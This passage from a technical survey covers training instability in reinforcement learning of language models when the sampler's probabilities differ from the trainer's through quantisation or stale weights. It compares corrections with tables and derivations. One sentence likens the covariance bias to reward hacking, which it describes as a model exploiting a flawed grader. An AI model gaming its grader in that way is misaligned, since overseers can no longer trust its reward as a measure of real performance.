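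$$\hat T=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the group-relative advantage of response $i$ and $g_i$ is the geometric mean of its token ratios $p_{k+1}/q_{k+1}$. If $\hat T$ falls below a small negative tolerance, the system restores the previous weights and optimiser state.

For example, take one right answer with an advantage of $+1$ and a geometric mean of 1.01, and one wrong answer with $-1$ and 0.99. Then $\hat T=-(1.01-0.99)/2=-0.01$. The trainer gives the right answer a higher probability than the sampler does, and the wrong answer a lower one, so the trainer's gain may not appear in the sampler. The tolerance never exceeded 0.004 in the experiments, so this update would fail the test.

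Comparing validation rewards before and after each update would be more direct but very noisy. With 512 responses and a success rate of one half, the standard error is about 0.02, which is probably larger than the gain from one update. The estimate $\hat T$ is less noisy because the advantages in each group sum to zero, so only differences between the two engines contribute.

However, $\hat T$ compares the new sampler with the new trainer, not with the old sampler, so it can reject an update that improved the sampler if the trainer improved even more. Liang and colleagues therefore describe it as a warning of risk and do not claim that it guarantees improvement.

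They trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics with an FP8 sampler. The table gives the average accuracy on five benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.42 | 50.86 |
| GRPO, dropping tokens with a ratio above 2 | 63.42 | 51.73 |
| GRPO with a falling learning rate | 65.66 | 52.23 |
| TIS only | 65.36 | – |
| Acceptance test only | 62.81 | – |
| MIPU | 66.71 | 53.97 |

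On both models, training with MIPU remained stable to the end, while runs with plain GRPO, the token mask or the falling learning rate all collapsed or declined sharply. The acceptance test prevented collapse even without TIS, but the model learned less, because the test can only accept or reject the updates it is given.

MIPU's lead of 1.35 points over TIS alone is modest, and most of it comes from AIME and AMC, the two smallest benchmarks. The evidence that MIPU stabilises training is stronger. Liang and colleagues ran a control that rejected updates at random. It discarded 67.0 per cent of its updates and still collapsed, whereas the run with the acceptance test discarded 53.5 per cent and did not, so the test does more than slow training down. It needs a suitable tolerance, though, since a stricter setting rejected almost every update after about 280 steps and learning stalled. The test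 also requires sampling a validation batch after every update, and the work put into rejected updates is lost.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy*, pursue the same goal with a penalty. They subtract $|p_{\text{old}}-q|$ from each token's advantage, so the model learns to avoid tokens on which the engines disagree. This stopped the collapse in their tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it slowed early learning and lowered the final score. Penalizing only gaps above a tolerance worked better, evidently because penalizing small gaps did more harm than the gaps themselves.

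### Why the mismatch grows during training

Rounding alone doesn't explain why the mismatch grows in so many failed runs, because the engines' arithmetic stays the same throughout. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, argue that biased token weights cause this growth. Let $X$ be a token's contribution to the training objective. Sampling from $q$ instead of $p_{\text{old}}$ changes the average of $X$ by approximately

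$$\mathbb{E}_q[X]-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{old}}}[X]\approx\operatorname{Cov}_{p_{\text{old}}}\!\Big(X,\ \frac{q}{p_{\text{old}}}\Big),$$

because $q/p_{\text{old}}$ averages 1 under the trainer. The system therefore optimises the intended objective plus this covariance. Dong and colleagues call the result *objective-level hacking*, by analogy with reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed grader.

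The formula measures the error but doesn't show why the gap between the engines should widen. The trainer treats $q$ and $p_{\text{old}}$ as constants, so the gradient has no term that directly favors disagreement between them. When the sampler assigns a token a higher probability than the trainer does, the extra weight narrows the gap if the advantage is positive and widens it if the advantage is negative. The evidence for a link between biased weights and growing mismatch therefore comes from the experiments.

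These experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B with four updates per batch, and measured mismatch as the standard deviation of $p_{\text{old}}/q$ over all tokens. TIS greatly slowed the growth of this mismatch but did not stop it. Because TIS leaves both engines unchanged, it can affect the mismatch only through the updates. Stricter clipping of single tokens, with an upper limit of 1.20 instead of 1.28, made the mismatch grow faster. With GSPO, which clips whole responses, the mismatch showed no such growth.

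GSPO differs from GRPO in more than its clip, so the team also distorted GSPO's weights, multiplying the weight of every token with a probability below 0.1 by 1.2, 2 or 3. The mismatch began to grow again, faster with larger factors, and performance declined. Setting the weight of these tokens to zero also made the mismatch grow, but random weights with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 did not. This is good evidence that bias, rather than variance, drives the growth, since a systematic change of 20 per cent was enough to cause it and random changes of similar size were not.

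The drift that score centering removes offers one way to understand this. Suppose both engines give two tokens probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The scores for a single logistic parameter are $0.05$ and $-0.95$, which average zero. Doubling the weight of the improbable token changes the average to

$$0.95\times0.05-2\times0.05\times0.95\approx-0.05.$$

The weights create drift even without any mismatch, whereas independent random weights leave the average at zero. This drift doesn't explain why the engines then disagree more. Raising the weight of improbable tokens pushes the model in the opposite direction from removing them, yet the mismatch grew in both cases.

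Over the same number of gradient steps, the mismatch measure rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266 in the mixture-of-experts model, but only from 0.0106 to 0.0108 in a dense 7-billion-parameter model trained on different data. Dong and colleagues suggest that switches between experts allow the mismatch to grow more. They also describe a feedback loop in which biased updates increase the mismatch, which then adds more bias. They acknowledge that other mechanisms may contribute to collapse.

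*Beyond Precision*, which controlled the mismatch by lowering the learning rate, also tested importance weights. Its uncorrected runs with Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed at about step 300. Most corrections only delayed the collapse, which was then more complete than in the uncorrected runs, and only token-level TIS prevented it. Lowering the learning rate does not always stabilize training either. Liang and colleagues found that a decaying learning rate did not keep training stable with an FP8 sampler.

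Training with VeXact's exact sampler and adding Dong and colleagues' distorted weights could test whether the feedback loop they describe needs the mismatch. If performance still declined, the distorted weights would be harmful in themselves, and the growing mismatch in the ordinary runs might be partly a symptom. If training stayed stable, the weights would have to cause their damage through the mismatch between the engines.

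## Whether stale weights and numerical errors need different corrections

The best correction seems to depend on where the mismatch comes from. In Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, score centering worked best with a quantised sampler but fell behind with a stale one. PPO collapsed under quantisation but not with stale weights. Li, Zhou and Lan explain the difference by how each error develops. They say numerical error stays about the same size throughout training, while the error from stale weights comes from the trainer's own updates and distorts later ones.

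### Splitting the gap between trainer and sampler

The importance ratio is the product of the update ratio and the mismatch ratio, so its logarithm is the sum of a *policy lag*, $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{old}})$, and a *numerical discrepancy*, $\log(p_{\text{old}}/q)$. Separating the two terms requires one extra log-probability per token, $\log p_{\text{old}}$. For the earlier token with $q=0.20$, $p_{\text{old}}=0.30$ and $p_\theta=0.33$, the lag is 0.095 nats and the discrepancy is 0.405 nats.

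Li, Zhou and Lan tracked both terms while training Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown for 40 steps. One sampler used 8-bit numbers and received new weights after every step, and its discrepancy stayed near 0.02 nats per token. The other used 16-bit numbers and kept the initial weights throughout. Its discrepancy was negligible, but its lag grew about a hundredfold.

They then measured how far training with each correction deviated from on-policy training. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the resulting model and an on-policy one, divided by the divergence between two independent on-policy runs. A deviation of 1 therefore matches the ordinary variation between on-policy runs.

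| Correction | Deviation, quantised | Deviation, stale | Deviation, both | Test accuracy, stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 345 | 107 | 0.2% |
| Token weights, cap 2 | 0.74 | 4.50 | 3.91 | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 31.7 | 28.1 | 12.2% |
| Token weights and centering | 1.11 | 2.10 | 2.61 | 32.0% |

Either correction was enough for quantisation, but with stale weights even the two combined fell well short of the 46.5 per cent that on-policy training reached. The staleness in this test was extreme, however, because the sampler never received an update.

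### How the lag feeds on itself

Score centering fails on stale data because the update does not shrink as the trainer learns. Suppose one token has reward $-1$, all others have reward 0, and a single logistic parameter sets the token's probability. The stale sampler still draws the token with probability 0.20, but the trainer has already lowered that probability to 0.02. The expected on-policy update would be $-0.02\times0.98\approx-0.02$. With centering it is $-0.20\times0.80=-0.16$, eight times as large, and it stays that size because the sampler keeps drawing the token at the old rate. Weighting by the exact importance ratio, $0.02/0.20=0.1$, brings the update back to about $-0.02$.

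To describe the loop in general, let $\Delta_k$ be the total change in the weights since the sampler last received them. The lag of a token is approximately $\Delta_k\cdot s_t$, and the bias that a correction leaves behind is approximately $-M\Delta_k$ for some matrix $M$. With step size $\eta$ and on-policy gradient $g_k$, the next change is

$$\Delta_{k+1}\approx(I-\eta M)\,\Delta_k+\eta\,g_k.$$

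In any direction where $M$ has a negative eigenvalue, the accumulated change enlarges itself. Sending new weights to the sampler resets $\Delta$ to zero.

Two measurements support this account. At step 20, the average lag under centering was $-0.66$ nats on tokens with negative advantage and $-0.37$ nats on tokens with positive advantage, whereas token weights produced no such difference. The extra distance the model moved under centering also grew faster than linearly with the product of learning rate and number of steps, which a constant bias would not cause. This held in all six fits, across two learning rates and three runs.

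The formula for the bias itself is less accurate. At step 20, the predicted bias had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the bias measured under centering and was more than 100 times too large. So there is good evidence that the loop exists, but the linear model cannot predict how strong it is.

### Effective sample size as a warning

Token weights break the loop only while few tokens reach the cap. On Qwen3-1.7B, which had larger updates, the effective sample size of the token ratios fell below one half at step 11. The deviation from on-policy training began rising at the same step and reached 152 by step 30. Final test accuracy was 0.5 per cent, compared with 33.4 per cent for the untrained model.

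The average lag was a poor early indicator of the drop in effective sample size. If the log-ratios were normally distributed with mean $\mu$, their variance would have to be $-2\mu$ for the ratio to average 1, and the effective sample size would be $e^{2\mu}$. At the measured mean of $-0.15$ nats, this formula gives 0.74, and it does not reach one half until three steps later. The true value is lower because a few tokens have large ratios.

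*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang and colleagues) reports the same order of events for whole-response ratios: the effective sample size collapses, then the divergence from the sampler jumps, and then the reward falls. A falling effective sample size is a useful warning, but a threshold of one half won't suit every system. In the paper's tool-use runs, with responses of up to 12,288 tokens, the whole-response value was 0.55 even on-policy, presumably because small numerical differences multiply over so many tokens. Each system would need its own on-policy baseline, computed with the same kind of ratio.

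### Where PPO measures movement from

PPO did much worse here than in Marek and Ryabinin's stale runs. Its deviation reached 699, compared with 534 for the same updates without clipping. Li, Zhou and Lan attribute this to the reference policy, which in their runs was the trainer's policy just before each batch.

For example, suppose a token has a probability of 0.20 under the sampler's weights and 0.50 under the trainer's weights at the start of a batch, and one update raises the trainer's probability to 0.52. The ratio to the trainer's starting probability is 1.04, so the clip allows further increases, but the ratio to the sampler's probability is 2.6, so a clip based on that ratio stops them. Resetting the reference at every batch therefore limits how far the policy moves in each batch, but not how far it moves from the sampler in total.

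Li, Zhou and Lan tested the sampler's weights as the reference only in their own correction, which had a deviation of 1.9, and not in ordinary PPO. A more recent reference is not necessarily harmful. The decoupled form uses a separate weight to correct for the difference between that reference and the sampler, and the PPO runs here had no such weight.

### The discrepancy-lag correction

Their method, the *discrepancy-lag correction* (DLC), treats the two errors separately. It gives each token a weight $w$, which is 0 if the clip drops the token and otherwise equals the update ratio $\rho=p_\theta/p_{\text{old}}$. It then centers the weighted score to remove the drift from the numerical discrepancy, so a sampled token $y_t$ contributes

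$$A_t\Big(w_{y_t}s_{y_t}-\mathbb{E}_{v\sim q}[w_v s_v]\Big).$$

The system also copies the trainer's weights to the sampler when the effective sample size of $\rho$ falls below one half. DLC reduces to score centering when the weights are fresh, and to PPO measured from the sampler's weights when the engines match and the clip is inactive.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B after 40 steps with a stale sampler, averaged over three runs:

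| Correction | Deviation | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Score centering | 7.6 | 15.9% |
| Token weights | 115 | 0.5% |
| Token weights, with the same rule for copying | 2.6 | 36.6% |
| DLC | 0.6 | 51.9% |
| On-policy training | 1.0 | 57.6% |

Each DLC run copied the weights only once, but that copy was essential. Without it, two of the three runs fell below the untrained model's accuracy and produced answers of about 26 tokens. Their deviation still stayed near 1, because it is measured on prefixes written by the initial model, and the collapse began on prefixes that this model rarely writes. A team that monitors divergence only on the sampler's responses could miss this kind of failure.

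The deviation can also overstate harm. In single runs on Qwen3-8B, centering had a deviation of 89 and reached 51.4 per cent accuracy, slightly above the 49.6 per cent for DLC, which had a deviation of 3.1. Combining token weights with centering gave the highest accuracy in these runs, 51.8 per cent.

DLC's advantage was smaller in a more realistic test, in which the sampler received new model weights after every step and lagged by at most four versions. DLC reached 55.9 per cent and ordinary token weights 52.9, again in one run each, but a step took 80 seconds with DLC and 44 with token weights. In the main test, a DLC step took 113 seconds and an on-policy step took 50, including about one second to copy the model weights. Updating the sampler every step would have been faster and more accurate on that system, so DLC makes sense only where waiting for fresh responses is slow.

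### What 40 steps can establish

The split between staleness and numerical discrepancy is an identity, so it holds in any run. That the numerical discrepancy stays constant has been observed only over 40 steps, with small dense models and responses of at most 377 tokens. The runs with a refreshed 8-bit sampler are the main test of this claim. The runs that combined quantisation with staleness add little support, because their sampler kept the same weights and so its discrepancy on a given token could not change.

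In longer runs, by contrast, the mismatch has grown during training. Dong and colleagues saw the mismatch ratio spread out as training continued, especially in a mixture-of-experts model. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang and colleagues suppressed the growth by cutting the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001.

The trainer's updates can thus change the numerical error too, though more slowly than they change the lag. Li, Zhou and Lan's distinction probably describes early training well, but a correction chosen for a constant error may fail later.

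### Staleness multiplied by the learning rate

A lag of 16 updates is harmless if each update is tiny, so the number of updates alone says little about how stale the data are. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of updates $S$ between refreshes of the sampler. They trained two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on mathematics using plain GRPO. Both models collapsed after the same numbers of updates:

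| Learning rate | $S=8$ | $S=16$ | $S=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.0000005 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.0000002 | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 0.0000001 | stable | stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on $S\eta$, the product of the interval between refreshes and the learning rate. Every run with a product of at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run at $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or above collapsed. Doubling the interval therefore requires halving the learning rate to keep the product the same.

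Among unstable runs, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate $\eta$. The number of updates before collapse times the learning rate was $3.2\times10^{-5}$ in every failed run. With $S=32$, for example, cutting the learning rate to a tenth delayed collapse from update 32 to update 320. A longer period of improvement therefore doesn't prove that a lower learning rate has fixed the problem. Rates between $5\times10^{-8}$ and $8\times10^{-8}$ did fix it, and the 3-billion-parameter model stayed stable for about 1,400 updates, more than twice as long as expected from the pattern in unstable runs.

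The exact agreement in the table is partly due to rounding, because Song and colleagues recorded collapses only at refreshes. They also ran most settings only once, and Qwen3-8B collapsed at twice the Llama models' total. These numbers need to be measured again for each model, but the pattern is useful for choosing the two settings together.

Li, Zhou and Lan's loop ends at every refresh, so it can't by itself explain a collapse after ten refreshes. Song and colleagues assume that the bias stays in the same direction from one refresh to the next. They show mathematically that such persistent feedback would produce a threshold in the product of lag and learning rate, but they don't derive the persistence itself. Near the threshold, the alignment of successive gradients looked the same as in stable runs until shortly before the collapse, so it also gives only a late warning.

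A schedule can lower the learning rate before trouble starts. In *Beyond Precision*, the schedule is triggered by a surge in response length, which came at around step 100, when responses grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. The schedule then halves the learning rate at intervals of about 1.8 times the number of steps before the surge, until the rate reaches a tenth of its initial value. This keeps early training fast, but the 1.8 factor is a rule of thumb from a few runs.

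Huang and colleagues' method, variance controlled policy optimization (VCPO), instead adjusts the learning rate to each batch:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{ESS}_{\text{now}}}{\text{ESS}_{\text{on-policy}}}}.$$

If the effective sample size falls to a quarter of its on-policy value, the learning rate halves. The square root comes from a common rule for scaling the learning rate with batch size in the Adam family of optimisers. VCPO caps whole-response weights at 8 but computes the effective sample size from the uncapped ones, so the cap cannot hide the problem. It also replaces the mean reward with the baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient,

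$$b=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2},$$

where $g_i$ is the summed score of response $i$.

With a lag of 10 updates, VCPO scored 71.6 per cent on the MATH-500 benchmark in 93 GPU hours, while synchronous training scored 72.0 per cent in 134. On the tool-use task, with a lag of 2, it matched synchronous training in 169 GPU hours instead of 420. Training with a fixed learning rate a tenth of the usual one was also more stable, but it was slower and reached lower accuracy. In Li, Zhou and Lan's single 40-step run on Qwen3-8B, VCPO trailed plain token weights by 42.6 to 51.0 per cent. Smaller updates may explain that, and a 40-step run is too short for the added stability to help.

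### Limiting how stale the data can get

Most asynchronous systems also limit staleness directly. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained up to 2.57 times as fast as the best synchronous systems with the same number of GPUs, and matched or improved on their final performance. AReaL stops admitting new prompts when the data would become too old, according to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026). When new weights arrive, it interrupts unfinished responses, recomputes their caches and continues generating. One response can therefore contain tokens from several versions of the policy, which AReaL handles with decoupled PPO.

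Decoupled PPO normally requires a forward pass to compute the extra policy's probabilities. Li, Wu and Shen approximate them in *A-3PO* with simple arithmetic on each token instead. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline* avoids mixing weight versions by letting each generator finish its current minibatch before it loads new weights. It uses unmodified GRPO because the lag stays small.

Finished responses can also go stale while they wait in a queue. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* measures this waiting time separately from generation time and discards responses based on the combined effect of the two. The number discarded depends on how full the queue is. This filtering gave better validation results than keeping every response, and retained most of the speed of unfiltered asynchronous training.

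*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* reports that clipping discards too many tokens when the data are stale, but that training without any limit improves at first and then collapses. *BAPO* (2025) also found that GRPO clips more tokens and loses entropy faster as staleness grows. To address this dilemma, *M2PO* (2025) limits how far the whole batch has diverged by masking high-variance tokens until the second moment of the ratios is at most 0.04. This threshold must refer to log-ratios, since the average squared ratio is at least 1, and it corresponds to typical changes in probability of about 20 per cent.

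The evidence on M2PO conflicts. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) treats it as a strong baseline, and the paper's own method beats it by only 1.4 points in a highly off-policy setting. In *Stable Asynchrony*, M2PO sometimes masked nearly every token and collapsed at lags of 10 and 12 updates. Huang and colleagues caution that their batches mix data of different ages, whereas M2PO's developers apparently used a fixed lag. Li, Zhou and Lan also mixed ages in their test, with a lag of up to four versions, and M2PO scored 23.8 per cent, less than half the score of token weights. M2PO may therefore suit systems in which all the data are equally old.

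### One correction for both errors

*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles stale weights and numerical errors with one ratio, the trainer's current probability divided by the one the sampler recorded. It weights each token by the full ratio and drops a whole response if its average two-outcome KL divergence, the measure from DPPO, exceeds a threshold, set between 0.001 and 0.01 in the experiments. An 8-bit sampler with a typical gap of 0.02 nats would produce an average divergence of about 0.0002, so the filter responds mainly to staleness.

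A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way stayed stable for 6,000 updates at a lag of about 4, and its average score on two years of AIME problems rose from 21.7 to 33.7 per cent. Without the filter, the score reached 30.6 per cent. The unfiltered run did not level off until about update 4,000, so a short comparison would not have shown the difference.

On another small model, applying the same threshold to single tokens led to collapse by update 1,237, while filtering whole responses kept training stable through update 2,160. Such filters can still be too strict. When Hu and colleagues required the geometric mean ratio to lie between 0.999 and 1.001, the filter discarded up to 99 per cent of their data and training collapsed.

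On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model at a lag of about 8, a version that replayed the sampler's experts stayed stable through 1,450 updates. A version without the filter was also doing well at update 1,000, so the filter's benefit there is unproven. These runs are still among the longest stale runs with a published comparison, and they are good evidence that moderate staleness does not require a separate correction for each error.

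### Rejection sampling for single tokens

Rejection sampling filters the data to make them on-policy instead of reweighting them. Let $M$ now be the largest value of $p/q$ over all tokens at a prefix. If the trainer accepts a sampled token with probability $(p/q)/M$ and discards it otherwise, the accepted tokens follow $p$ exactly.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, give accepted tokens a weight of 1 but keep the rejected ones with their ordinary ratio. They wrongly describe the result as unbiased. In the two-token example with $p=(0.6,0.4)$ and $q=(0.5,0.5)$, $M$ is 1.2, so the trainer always accepts the first token and accepts the second two thirds of the time. The first token's total weight is 0.50 and the second's is $0.333+0.167\times0.8=0.467$, which is close to the sampler's equal proportions. Under a constant reward of 1, the drift is $-0.08$,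 compared with $-0.10$ without any correction. It would be zero with ordinary token weights, or if the rejected tokens were discarded.

Their error bound shrinks as the weights move closer to 1, so by that standard using no weights at all would be best. The method may still help in practice, and Li and colleagues report consistent gains on several Qwen3 models in mathematics and search tasks. If so, it probably helps by reducing noise rather than by correcting the mismatch more accurately. Even if it rejected single tokens correctly, the prefixes would still be those the sampler generated.

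### Whether stale data need weights at all

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, which found that GSPO's clip worked as well without its importance weight, gives a theoretical reason to doubt that weights matter. Suppose training maximises the reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the old trainer. At the optimum, the quantity

$$R(y)-\tau\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

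is the same for every response to a prompt. A trainer can approach this condition by reducing the squared differences between pairs of responses. The first step, taken at $p=p_{\text{old}}$, is proportional to

$$\sum_i\big(R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)\big)\,\nabla\log p(y_i),$$

which is GRPO's update without the division by the standard deviation. Nothing in this derivation requires the responses to come from $p_{\text{old}}$. On this view, off-policy training works because something keeps the updates small, and reweighting the data is optional.

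The argument shows that group-relative updates have a sensible objective on any data, but the plain update matches the squared loss only at the first step. After that, the squared loss pulls the policy back towards $p_{\text{old}}$. The plain update does not, so it needs a clip or a penalty. In Li, Zhou and Lan's runs, the uncorrected policy gradient, which had neither, ended at zero accuracy even at a lag of no more than four versions, while training with token weights reached 52.9 per cent.

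That comparison does not refute the sceptical view, because the uncorrected run had no regularisation. Hu and colleagues' agent experiment does not settle the question either. They removed the token weights and the filter together, and success on familiar tasks fell from 81 to 35 per cent at step 40, so either change could have caused the drop.

On stale data, a clip can replace much of the importance weight's effect if it measures how far the policy has moved from the sampler's weights. In the earlier example, centering kept pushing a bad token down after its probability had fallen from 0.20 to 0.02. With a clip at 0.8, the updates from that token would have stopped at 0.16. The importance ratio also breaks this loop, but it does so by shrinking the updates gradually. Neither PPO's clip on the update ratio nor the KL penalty in this derivation removes the drift from a quantised sampler,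 which is present before the first update. The case for token weights or centering therefore remains much stronger for that error than for stale data.
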